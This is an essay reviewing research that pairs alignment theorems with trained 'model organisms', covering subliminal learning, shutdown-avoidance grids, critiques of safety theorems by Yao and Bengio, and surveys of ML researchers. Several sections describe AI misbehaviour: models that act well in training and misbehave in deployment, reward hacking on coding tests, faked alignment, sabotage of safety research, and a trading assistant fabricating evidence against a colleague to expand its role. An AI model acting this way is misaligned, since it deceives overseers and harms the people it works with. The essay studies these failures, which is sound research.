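In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed deliberately building examples of the failures that worried them most, such as a model tricking the people who train it. They thought there was almost no strong empirical evidence for these failures. Their four levels of realism can be applied to the grid as follows.

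| When the behavior appears | Version for the shutdown grid | What it adds to the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| When researchers train or prompt for it directly | Penalize the robot for entering shutdown | A network can represent the behavior |
| In a setup that makes it likely | Deal the numbers at random and reward nothing else | The theorem's mechanism can work in a trained network |
| In training that resembles normal practice | Use rewards that engineers would write for a real task | Evidence for the bridging assumption |
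| Even when training discourages it | Have engineers try to make the robot accept shutdown | Evidence that the tendency survives countermeasures |

The proposal describes organisms at the lowest level as "merely existence proofs". They still go beyond Russell's coffee-fetching machine, which is a calculation about an optimal policy, because they are trained networks. But they are not evidence that trained models tend to behave this way, since the researchers chose the outcome. Only the highest level directly tests how far engineers can push training toward goals that accept shutdown.

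The Anthropic researchers hoped to measure how far away a failure is by how much unrealistic steering it takes to produce. One of their examples is a model that behaves well in training and misbehaves once deployed. At first, researchers would tell the model in its prompt to do this and label every input as training or deployment. Next they would train the prompt's effect into the model and drop the prompt. Finally they would remove the labels, so that the model had to work out from the inputs whether it was still in training. If the behavior disappeared at one of these stages, they would treat the difficulty of producing it as evidence that alignment is easier than expected.

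### Matching the model to the theorem

A pairing supports a theorem only if the model shows the behavior for the theorem's reason. An author could proceed in four steps:

1. Identify the mechanism. On the grid, the robot compares the squares where it could stay, and shutdown is only one of nine that might be best.
2. Build a model that meets the assumptions. Train a network that sees all nine numbers, on many random dealings, until it nearly always settles on the highest.
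3. Remove one assumption and repeat. For example, stop training early, or replace the random dealings with rewards that engineers would write.
4. Report the steering. List the prompts, hints and special rewards, and the setups that failed to produce the behavior.

Suppose another team trains a network with a penalty for entering the shutdown corner. That network avoids shutdown in every dealing, and the network from step 2 avoids it in about eight-ninths of them, so the two could easily look the same after a handful of trials. Only the network from step 2 illustrates the theorem, because it enters the shutdown corner when the highest number is there, while the penalized network still stays out.

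Researchers can test whether the theorem and the trained model share a mechanism. If the theorem explains the behavior, removing its mechanism from the model should remove the behavior, and changing something else while keeping the mechanism should leave the behavior in place. The 2023 proposal acknowledges that researchers might induce misalignment by a different mechanism from the one that would cause it in practice, so a remedy that works on the model organism might not work on the real problem. It recommends inducing each failure in several ways.

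### The subliminal learning theorem

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025), one of the best-known examples, pairs a theorem with experiments on a small network and on language models. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait.

In the theorem, a teacher network and a student network start with identical parameters. The teacher takes one small gradient step on its own task. The student then takes one small gradient step toward matching the teacher's outputs on inputs that may be unrelated to that task. Cloud and colleagues prove that the student's step cannot point away from the teacher's.

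Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give a version that shows why. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output the student sees changes with each parameter. The teacher's step changes those outputs by about JΔ. A student that minimizes squared error then moves by ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two steps is

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

This is a positive number times a square, so it is never negative. It is positive whenever the teacher's step changed an output that the student sees. Since Δ pointed downhill on the teacher's task, a small enough student step that overlaps positively with Δ also improves the student at that task.

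For example, suppose the networks have two parameters, a and b, and the student is trained only to match the teacher's output, a + 2b. If the teacher's training raises a by 0.1, the output rises by 0.1. Training the student to match this raises both of its parameters, b by twice as much as a. The student's a moves in the same direction as the teacher's, even though the student has no information about the teacher's task. But if the teacher's training raises a by 0.2 and lowers b by 0.1, the output doesn't change, so the student's parameters don't change either.

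The theorem is a conditional guarantee about a first step. It does not establish how large the overlap is, whether later steps keep it, or whether transfer can happen without identical starting parameters.

### The digit experiment

The small-network experiment uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the ten digits and a few auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same initial parameters as the teacher and learns to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. In the original experiment, the student classified more than half of the real digits correctly without training on any digit images or labels, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

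This setup goes beyond the theorem because both networks take many steps. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the mechanism still operates over many steps. They repeated the experiment 100 times with three auxiliary outputs, and the student's average accuracy was 55 percent. At each step, they compared the direction that would best match the teacher with the direction that would best improve digit classification. The cosine similarity between the two was positive on 78 percent of steps, but its average was only 0.0075, where 1 means identical directions.

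Kitkana and Arora then removed the overlapping part from every step. The student matched the auxiliary outputs about as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10 percent. So the student learns to classify digits because many very small overlaps add up.

A sharp drop was to be expected, however, because the intervention removes whatever would directly improve digit classification, whatever its source. The drop therefore doesn't show that the overlap comes from the shared starting parameters. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides that part of the evidence with controlled experiments in the same kind of setup, where transfer required a shared start. Together, the two studies make a good case that the theorem's mechanism explains the digit experiment.

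### Where the language-model experiments go beyond the theorem

In the main language-model experiment, researchers prompt a model to love owls and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything but numbers, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy becomes more likely to name the owl as its favorite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found such transfer reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and for a few animals in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba.

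| Theorem | Digit network | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Same starting parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Teacher takes one gradient step | Many steps | None, only a prompt |
| Student takes one gradient step | Many steps | Many steps |
| Plain gradient descent on all parameters | All parameters, but a different optimizer | A small set of added parameters |
| Student matches the teacher's numerical outputs | Yes, the auxiliary ones | No, it learns from filtered text |

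The prompted teacher is the most serious mismatch. Its parameters are identical to the student's, so Δ is zero and the theorem implies nothing about the student. Cloud and colleagues also got transfer from teachers fine-tuned to have the preference, which fits the theorem better.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) find in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activity. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Adding a fixed vector to a layer has the same effect as changing a bias parameter there, so a prompted teacher may behave as if it had taken a small step.

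The choice of training method raises more doubt. The theorem describes plain gradient descent on all of a network's parameters, but two studies found no effect in the conditions closest to those. Nief and colleagues report that the effect disappears in their models when they train all the parameters. When they train a set of added parameters instead, the effect depends heavily on the size of that set. It also depends on the prompt. In one test, Qwen's answers mentioned wolves 50 percent of the time with the system prompt used in fine-tuning but only 13 percent without a system prompt, compared with 9 percent before fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent did not transfer preferences at all.

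Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They did get transfer by training all the parameters of a small language model, Pythia-160M, with plain gradient descent, although this needed a much higher learning rate than the usual optimizer does. None of these results contradicts the theorem, because a guaranteed overlap can be too small to notice. But they make it doubtful that the theorem explains the effect in larger models.

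Researchers also disagree about whether the starting parameters have to match. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they do, but Tang and colleagues found that transfer can happen without a match, although matching often helps a great deal. They counted how often a student ended up with a stronger preference than every student in a control group. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, this happened in 97 percent of runs, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among those runs. When both the starting parameters and the order of the training data differed, it happened in 19 percent of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points. They also found some transfer between Pythia and OLMo, a different family of models.

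Tang and colleagues refuted the claim that transfer requires a shared start. That claim is not part of the theorem, but a reader who thought it was would conclude that they had refuted the theorem too. Their result suggests that preferences can pass between language models by a route the theorem doesn't describe, possibly through how often each number appears. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40 to 92 percent of the transfer remained in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo.

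Transfer required a shared initialization in the digit experiment but not in Tang and colleagues' language models, so "subliminal learning" may refer to at least two mechanisms. An author could fairly say that the theorem explains the digit experiment and that it motivated the language-model experiments but doesn't explain them.

### Predicting where the behavior should fail

A pairing is more convincing if the theory also predicts when the behavior will be weak or absent. Li and colleagues provide a second pair of this kind, with a more detailed theorem about the digit network. They separate the layers that all the outputs share from the final layer, and again begin with one step for each network. After the student trains on a noise image, its scores for a real digit change by approximately

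ηη_T MMᵀ(−g)

Here η and η_T are the step sizes of the student and teacher, and −g is the direction that would most improve the teacher's scores for that digit. The matrix M describes the path from the auxiliary outputs through the shared layers to the digit outputs. Multiplying a vector by MMᵀ never reverses its direction, so the student's scores can't move against −g.

The formula leads to three predictions. Transfer should need shared starting parameters, because otherwise the two halves of MMᵀ don't match. It should weaken when there are few auxiliary outputs, because M can have only as many independent directions as there are outputs. And random noise should work better than structured images, which may activate too little of what the network uses for digits. Li and colleagues confirmed all three in experiments. They then dropped the assumption that the teacher takes a single step, which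 adds terms from the teacher's other training examples. These terms can help or hinder transfer, but a helpful part of the original form remains.

Zhang and Chen tested a similar theory in a case where it predicts failure. They trained a network on both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then retrained a copy to confuse trousers with sandals. Next, they trained a student, starting from the original network, to match only the copy's digit outputs. They calculated how much of the relevant change in the copy's parameters was visible in those outputs, and compared this with how much of the confusion the student picked up.

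| Network | Share of the change visible in the digit outputs | Student's confusion relative to the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | About 0 | About 0 |
| Small fully connected network | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Simulated quantum network | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The theory puts the three networks in the right order and correctly predicts that the first will transfer almost nothing. It is less accurate about amounts because the fully connected student picked up much more of the confusion than the visible share would suggest. In the setup with auxiliary outputs, Zhang and Chen also found that transfer became less efficient when the teacher had moved very far from its starting point, where a theorem about a first step should no longer be reliable.

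### Same behavior, different internals

Language models are much harder to match to a theorem, and two studies from 2026 suggest that their behavior alone is a poor guide to how they work inside. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to each have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They built 61 of these models using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

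Szablewski and colleagues then tried to uncover the quirks from the models' internal activity. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activity in words. It identified the quirk 41 percent of the time on average. They also trained 96 more models on the outputs of either prompted models or the first set of organisms. The oracle's average fell to 16 percent for those trained on the first set's outputs, although they showed the quirks at similar rates. It fell to 11 percent for organisms whose makers had built the quirk into one of the model's original training stages, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise.

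This study used small models with harmless quirks, and it measured how easily tools could detect a quirk, which is only indirect evidence about mechanisms. Still, it weakens the argument that an organism that behaves as a theorem predicts must also work as the theorem describes. The study also found no simple way to make the organisms more realistic. Mixing unrelated data into the training made the oracle less accurate in two of eight comparisons, more accurate in two, and made little difference in the other four.

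Building a model organism can also damage it. In *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment tested three published collections of organisms and found that almost all of the organisms had less coherent preferences than the models they came from. Theorems like Turner's assume an agent with consistent preferences, so an organism that has lost them doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, even if it resists shutdown.

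The group found stranger side effects in AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviors. Some of these models had been trained on invented documents about an AI system called PRISM-4. They mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer unprompted in 15 percent of 18,584 responses. One model named PRISM-4 as the inspiration for a book when asked why the author had written it. Another model used its reasoning format correctly only 56 percent of the time, down from 100 percent.

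Some readers thought the evidence of damage was weaker than the title suggested. One of AuditBench's developers replied that they had trained the models without reasoning, which probably explained the formatting failures, and that their core results came from a different set of models. Another commenter pointed out that a model trained to be poetic will naturally follow precise instructions less well. These points plausibly explain some of the declines, but not the leaked documents. An author who builds an organism should therefore compare it with the original model on tasks unrelated to the theorem.

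### Misalignment that follows from reward hacking

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by setting up only the beginning of a failure and observing what follows. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, using reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's real training. A model could earn reward on these tasks by fooling the tests instead of solving the problem. Models that learned to do this also misbehaved in unrelated situations, sabotaging safety research, cooperating with malicious actors and pretending to be aligned.

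Nobody had trained the models to do those things, which makes this misalignment more realistic than a planted quirk. But the researchers did steer the models toward cheating by giving them hints about how to fool the tests or training them on documents about it. On the 2023 scale, the experiment falls between normal training and a setup that makes the behavior likely.

Later studies varied the amount of steering and the models:

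- Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B hints about cheating on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, and those that never learned to did not.
- Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. As *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarizes their results, the models cheated consistently but became misaligned only in some tests and some runs.
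- The experiments in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* itself, which used reinforcement learning alone, produced no misaligned behavior. They also produced very little successful cheating, so they barely tested whether cheating leads to misalignment.

A theorem about flawed rewards would explain only part of the behavior in these experiments. Suppose someone proves that an agent rewarded for passing tests will end the program before the tests run whenever that is easier than solving the problem. A model that learns this trick illustrates the theorem. But in one of Jose and Stastny's evaluations, a model working as a trading assistant could fabricate evidence that a human colleague had broken the law, to get the firm to expand the AI's role. The theorem doesn't explain why learning to cheat on coding tests would make a model more likely to do that, since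 framing a colleague doesn't pass any tests.

The test of shared mechanism confirms that optimizing the flawed reward can't fully explain the misalignment. Jose and Stastny trained some models on the same reward but with an extra instruction that cheating was acceptable in this case. These models still cheated and collected the reward, but they were about as well aligned as models that had never cheated. What the model associates with cheating therefore seems to matter too. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same, but Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from such instructions. They thought their misalignment rates were too low and their error bars too wide to say much about it.

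It is easy to mistakenly pair a theorem with an experiment that shares its name but involves a different mechanism, because alignment researchers use broad names such as "reward hacking", "power-seeking" and "subliminal learning" for both formal definitions and observed behavior. Readers who see the same term in both places tend to assume that one explains the other.

Jose and Stastny also found that a model can seem to meet an assumption without meeting it. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained some models on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behavior. These models then spoke favorably of cheating and defended this view in debates. But after learning to cheat, they were more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents (scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36). An author whose theorem assumes that an agent has a certain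 belief or goal can't confirm this just by asking the model.

A theorem about flawed rewards would be better paired with a test that measures what the theorem is about. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026), the model earns reward for passing tests, and the researchers can separately check whether its answer is mathematically correct. The gap between the two directly measures how much the model gains by cheating. But *Countdown-Code* also reports that models learned to cheat from example solutions when as few as 1 percent of the examples contained cheating, and that the cheating resurfaced during reinforcement learning. To test a theorem about optimization, an author would have to start with a model that had seen no such examples, because otherwise the model might just be copying them.

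## Three recent theorem papers and how they word their claims

Three papers from 2025 and 2026 state sweeping conclusions about AI safety as theorems. In two, Jasper Yao argues that perfect safety is impossible. In the third, a team led by Yoshua Bengio argues that one proposed kind of AI system would very probably be safe. None of these authors trained a model to test their theorem, so their claims depend on the proofs.

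### An impossibility claim about every useful network

A universal approximator is a family of functions, such as neural networks of unlimited size, that contains a close match for every continuous function. The main theorem in Yao's *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) is that any universal approximator useful for real-world tasks will inevitably have catastrophic failures. The abstract's strongest claim is that "perfect alignment is not an engineering challenge but a mathematical impossibility".

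This is stronger than an ordinary impossibility claim because it implies that every useful network has catastrophic failures, so a single counterexample would refute it.

Yao begins the proof by citing the mathematician Hassler Whitney to argue that almost every smooth function is dense with points where its behavior changes abruptly. Yao then argues that real tasks require such functions, because researchers find adversarial examples (inputs with tiny changes that cause large errors) in all kinds of models. The last step is that a universal approximator can approximate every continuous function, including these.

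Yao misreads Whitney in the first step, confusing what is common among functions with what is common among inputs. A typical smooth map from one plane to another has folds along curves and cusps at isolated points, like a cloth pressed flat. Most such maps can have folds even though the folds take up none of the plane's area. In the last step, Yao confuses a family of networks with one trained network. The family also contains networks that give the same output for every input, and it doesn't follow that a trained network must do so. The only remaining support is the adversarial examples, which are good evidence about existing models but can't show that every possible useful model has the same weakness.

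Yao also gives a numerical version. For a sufficiently large network with complexity C (its number of neurons or parameters) and d input dimensions, the share of inputs that are "(ε, δ)-safe" is at most

K × exp(−αC/δᵈ)

where K and α are positive constants. Yao never defines "(ε, δ)-safe", but the discussion of adversarial examples suggests that an input is safe if moving it by less than δ changes the output by less than ε.

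On that reading, the bound moves in the wrong direction as δ shrinks. A smaller δ makes the requirement easier to meet, so the share of safe inputs should grow or stay the same, but the formula pushes it toward zero. For any continuous network on a bounded input space, a small enough δ makes every input safe. The theorem as stated is therefore false for all of these networks, including useful ones.

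Yao uses a similar formula to calculate the largest safe network. With two input variables, a δ of 0.001 and a requirement that 99 percent of inputs be safe, the limit is about 0.00003, so even one neuron is too many. But a single ReLU neuron, a common type whose output stays at zero up to a threshold and then rises steadily, has only one boundary, a straight line. In a disc of radius 1, at most about 0.13 percent of points lie within 0.001 of that line. Even at the line, the output changes slope but doesn't jump.

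One corollary is headed "AI Safety Research Impossibility", but it claims only that any AI system able to solve alignment for universal approximators must itself be unaligned. Even if this were true, human researchers could still work on the problem and check a proof written by an unaligned system. Yao derives the corollary from the main theorem, so it has no independent support.

A version of the abstract's sentence that claims only what the argument establishes would be:

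> "Any family of networks that can approximate every continuous function includes some networks whose output changes sharply when the input changes slightly."

This removes almost all of the sentence's force. It is now an existence claim that follows directly from the 1989 universal approximation theorem. It doesn't imply that training would ever produce such a network. The experiments on adversarial examples are much better evidence that training does produce one.

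### From worst-case complexity to advice about real systems

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents five "pillars of impossibility". The best supported is a theorem that deciding whether a policy is safe on every input is coNP-complete. In problems of this class, a single counterexample proves that the answer is no, and a complete problem is as hard as any other in the class. No algorithm can solve every case quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

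The proof turns a logical formula into a policy that behaves safely on exactly those inputs that make the formula true. The formula "p or not p" is always true, so its policy is safe on every input. The formula "p or q" is false when both parts are false, so its policy is unsafe on one of its four inputs. A fast method of verifying every such policy would also quickly tell us which formulas are always true, which is a coNP-complete problem. The argument holds for any system that can implement such formulas compactly.

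The theorem is an impossibility claim about methods that must work for every policy. In the plain-language summary, Yao turns it into a claim about "powerful AI", for which the time a safety check takes "could exceed the age of the universe". Yao also writes there that the results force a choice between limiting capability, accepting unverifiable risk and inventing new safety methods.

A result about the hardest policies in a class doesn't establish the same result for the particular system a company builds. As with Turing's halting problem, engineers may be able to verify the cases they care about, and they can choose designs that are easier to check. Yao's third option includes systems that are safe by construction, so the advice may be sensible, but the theorem doesn't make it necessary.

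Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable system with the wrong goals would search for the rare situations in which it can do harm. This is a good reason to worry about every input, but the theorem also involves a worst case over policies. A system that searches for dangerous inputs isn't necessarily one of the policies that are hard to verify.

Someone could make a policy hard to verify by hiding a flaw in it. Yao tries to construct such a policy, using a secret cryptographic key to determine when it causes a catastrophe. But this policy misbehaves on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would expose it with a probability of about 1,023 in 1,024.

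Yao writes in the abstract that verification is coNP-complete "even for non-zero error tolerances". The proof covers only tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of bits in the input. Failing on even one input exceeds such a tolerance, so a policy must still be perfect to pass.

Yao expects society to demand an error rate of at most one in a billion from high-impact systems, and claims that this rate falls in the hard region for any sufficiently complex system. But the region covered by the proof shrinks as inputs get longer, and one in a billion is outside it once inputs are 30 bits long, or about four characters of text.

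If testers draw about 3 billion random inputs and none causes a failure, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below one in a billion. This works for inputs of any length, but it doesn't protect against an adversary who chooses the inputs or a change in the kind of inputs the system receives.

The geometric pillar has a more basic error. Yao claims that the parameter settings that make a ReLU network robustly safe have measure zero, so a randomly chosen setting has zero probability of being safe. In the proof, a network is safe if its safety margin is at least ε, and the margin changes continuously with the parameters. If some network has a margin of 2ε, all settings close enough to its own have margins above ε, so the safe settings have positive measure.

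Yao's own experiment gives no sign that the safe set has measure zero either. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372 percent) had a hazard probability below the chosen limit of 1 percent. A related theorem, that training almost never reaches the safe set, assumes most of its conclusion by taking as axioms that the set is extremely thin and that training paths avoid thin sets.

The sentence about the age of the universe could become:

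> "Unless P = NP, no algorithm can quickly determine, for every policy, whether that policy is safe on every input."

The rewritten sentence no longer includes a claim about how long it takes to check a powerful AI system, because the theorem doesn't establish that. It still gives readers a good reason not to count on a universal safety checker. In the discussion section, Yao calls the results "not a declaration of impossibility", which fits the rewritten sentence much better than it fits the abstract.

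### A conditional guarantee for an honest predictor

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues analyze Scientist AI, a proposed system under development at LawZero, the Montréal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director. Its central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. Training pushes these estimates toward a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a set of starting beliefs and a fixed dataset. Training must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers.

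Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the probability of a harm chosen by the designers. If the estimated increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. The Bayesian posterior determines this increase, so a hazard that the data don't reveal would not count.

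To state the theorem, Bengio and colleagues sort Predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and let C be the most that training can multiply a band's dangerous share. Then, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If R is one in a million and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a thousand. If C is a million, the bound is 100 percent and therefore useless.

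The proof is valid and takes only a few lines. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C × R, so the share across all bands is too. The guarantee is conditional, but the formal condition on C is only that it be finite. The paper also assumes that training can't produce anything that had zero probability at the start, which makes C finite whenever there are finitely many bands.

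In the abstract, Bengio and colleagues write that they prove the probability is "small", under assumptions about training and "the argued sparsity of dangerous Predictors". They state these conditions openly, but they prove only that the probability is "at most C × R". They argue separately, without proof, that C and R are both small.

The proof also doesn't use honesty or the ban on rewarding consequences, so it would apply equally to a model trained to please its users. The theorem therefore doesn't establish the link between honesty and safety that Bengio described in an interview with 80,000 Hours, where he said the approach is based on the notion that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". Honesty and the ban matter only in the informal argument that R and C are small.

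### Whether the two numbers are small

Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* argues that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small fraction of possible predictors. This is a count, like the eight-ninths on the shutdown grid, and C measures how far training can depart from it. The paper similarly argues that R is small because the harms it covers usually require many coordinated errors.

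In one example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If a Predictor had an independent 1 percent chance of making each error, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues call this illustrative and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

But one flaw can cause all 10,000 errors. Suppose that in some band, one Predictor in a thousand rates every reply as harmless. A manipulative chatbot would get past all of those Predictors, so R would be at least 0.001. The authors expect such broad errors to move a Predictor into a different loss band. That doesn't help the main theorem, because R is the largest share in *any* band. A version in an appendix treats each band separately, but it explicitly assumes that dangerous Predictors are rare.

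The guardrail's rule makes such a flaw more plausible. The rule compares the predicted harm with and without an answer, so a Predictor that gives the same estimate in both cases never triggers it. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure would make at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The guardrail blocks the answer after estimating a 30 percent chance that releasing it would cause harm. A partly trained Predictor might predict the chemistry correctly but not have learned to predict the effects of its own answers. The system would then release the answer.

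That Predictor has no hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes and human misuse from their scope, but they define "dangerous" only by how much the deployment raises the risk of harm, so R and C have to account for Predictors like this one. Bengio and colleagues do require training to give real weight to questions about harm, which should make the flaw less common.

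### Checking the conditions in a trained system

Engineers could read the training code to check one of the design's requirements, that training never rewards or selects a Predictor because of the effects of its answers. The proof doesn't use this requirement, and the numbers it does use are far harder to check. To be 95 percent confident that the dangerous share of just one band was below one in a million, researchers would need to test about 3 million random Predictors from that band and find none dangerous. A random network is almost never a good predictor, so random sampling would practically never produce one from the low-loss bands, where successful training ends up.

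Bengio and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that nobody can directly compute R or C in practice, and that a search for dangerous Predictors could show that R isn't small but couldn't certify that it is. They suggest that sampling methods from statistical physics might help. They also give only requirements for preparing the training data, not a completed algorithm, so there isn't yet a full design to test.

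The wider safety case also requires that the ideal posterior itself be safe behind the guardrail. Many individually acceptable answers could add up to a large risk. For example, if each answer added 0.05 to the log-odds of harm, 100 answers would multiply the odds by about 148. According to the paper, developers must check or assume this condition for each deployment.

This paper is still the most carefully worded of the three. It reserves the label "theorem" for formal results, and its introduction explains what it does not establish. Some of LawZero's publicity is less careful. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as "not an absolute guarantee", but also claims there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". *The Case for Scientist AI* concludes unconditionally that the training "does not produce a schemer". *The Scientist AI* describes the aim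 as a system "incapable of holding or pursuing goals of its own", whereas the theorem only bounds a probability.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a response to the broader proposal, argues that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as AI agents, and that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons. Either concern could be a good reason not to rely on the system, but it would not make the theorem false, because the theorem gives a low probability only if R and C are small enough.

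The abstract's claim could become:

> "We prove that the probability of training a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest dangerous share of any loss band before training and C is the most that training multiplies a band's share."

Removing the word "small" also removes the claim that the system would probably be safe. Researchers can still see from the rewrite which two numbers they would have to estimate, so it keeps more practical value than the rewritten sentence about universal approximators.

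### Questions for a reviewer

- Does the paper define every term in the theorem, including "safe" or "dangerous"?
- Is the theorem true for the simplest cases, such as a network with one neuron or one whose output never changes?
- Which assumptions does the proof actually use, and do any of them already contain the conclusion?
- Does "every" or "probably" refer to inputs, to possible systems or to training runs?
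- Do the numbers the theorem covers include those that matter in practice?
- What measurement on a trained system would show that it meets the conditions, and can anyone carry it out?
- Does the strongest sentence in the abstract, summary or press release keep those conditions?

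## Whether modest claims still persuade machine learning researchers

Part of the reason for proving an alignment theorem is to win machine learning researchers' trust, so modest wording is of little use if it loses that trust. The closest studies offer only indirect evidence about whether it does, because none showed machine learning researchers the same theorem in different wordings.

### Which readings conference authors preferred

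*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) reports a small pilot study of eight introductions to AI safety. About 28 researchers, chosen at random from those with papers at three leading machine learning conferences, rated each reading from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

| Overall preference | Reading | Place in the reading order |
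|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt's blog posts on how AI changes as it grows | 3 |
| 2–3 | Vael Gates's talk on interviews with about 100 AI researchers | 7 |
| 2–3 | Sam Bowman's essay urging language researchers to engage with AI safety | 1–2 |
| 4–5 | John Schulman's post on frequent arguments about alignment | 8 |
| 4–5 | Stuart Russell's short essay on AI risk | 1–2 |
| 6 | Paul Christiano's talk on alignment research | 6 |
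| 7 | Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard | 5 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI | 4 |

In their comments, the researchers often asked to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation, and a focus on fear or existential risk. Gates and Burns concluded that researchers prefer technical material written for a machine learning audience, usually by machine learning researchers, and called for more technical papers to share with them.

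The pilot gives no support to proofs in particular, because none of the eight readings was a theorem paper. It gives only weak support to a technical style, because the readings differed in many other ways. The researchers could see who had written each one. They all read them in the same order, and the three they liked least came fourth, fifth and sixth, so some researchers may have been getting tired. Gates's talk did well although it reports interviews and contains little technical material. The differences near the top were also small. On the liking question, Steinhardt averaged 5.7 and Gates 5.4, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

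The pilot also measured approval, not persuasion. A reader of the post pointed out that the best-liked pieces contain less about existential risk, and suggested asking how much each reading had changed the researchers' views. A reading that matches what researchers already believe can score well on all three questions without changing their minds.

Carlsmith's talk, which came last in the ratings, argues in prose for a conclusion close to the one the power-seeking theorems are meant to support. A theorem might do better with the same audience because it is more technical, or just as badly because the audience dislikes the conclusion. The ratings are consistent with both possibilities, but the 2019 debate favors the second, since LeCun and Zador did not dispute Russell's calculation and still rejected his conclusion. The researchers' request for empirical evidence is more encouraging for authors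 who pair a theorem with a trained model.

### How well experts know the informal argument

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience. Most were academics, and about 9 percent were AI safety researchers. Only about a tenth of those invited took part, and people with strong views on AI safety may have been more likely to answer.

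Of these experts, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Another 21 percent said they knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract wrongly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it.) Only 33 percent were unfamiliar with the alignment problem. The experts weren't ignorant of theory in general, since only 41 percent were unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a fairly specialized topic in machine learning.

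Many of them accepted the conclusion without knowing the term. About half agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems, while 35 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". An author who mentions instrumental convergence in an abstract can't assume that readers know the argument behind it. Many readers may first meet the argument through the theorem, and could easily mistake the theorem for the whole argument.

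Experts who knew the concept better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The safety researchers in the sample would strengthen the correlation if they are more familiar with the concept and more worried than the other experts.

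In Field's survey, each expert read one of four short texts, assigned at random: Russell's essay, an older warning by Bill Joy about technology, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a magazine article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor existential risk. The experts rated nine statements about AI before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

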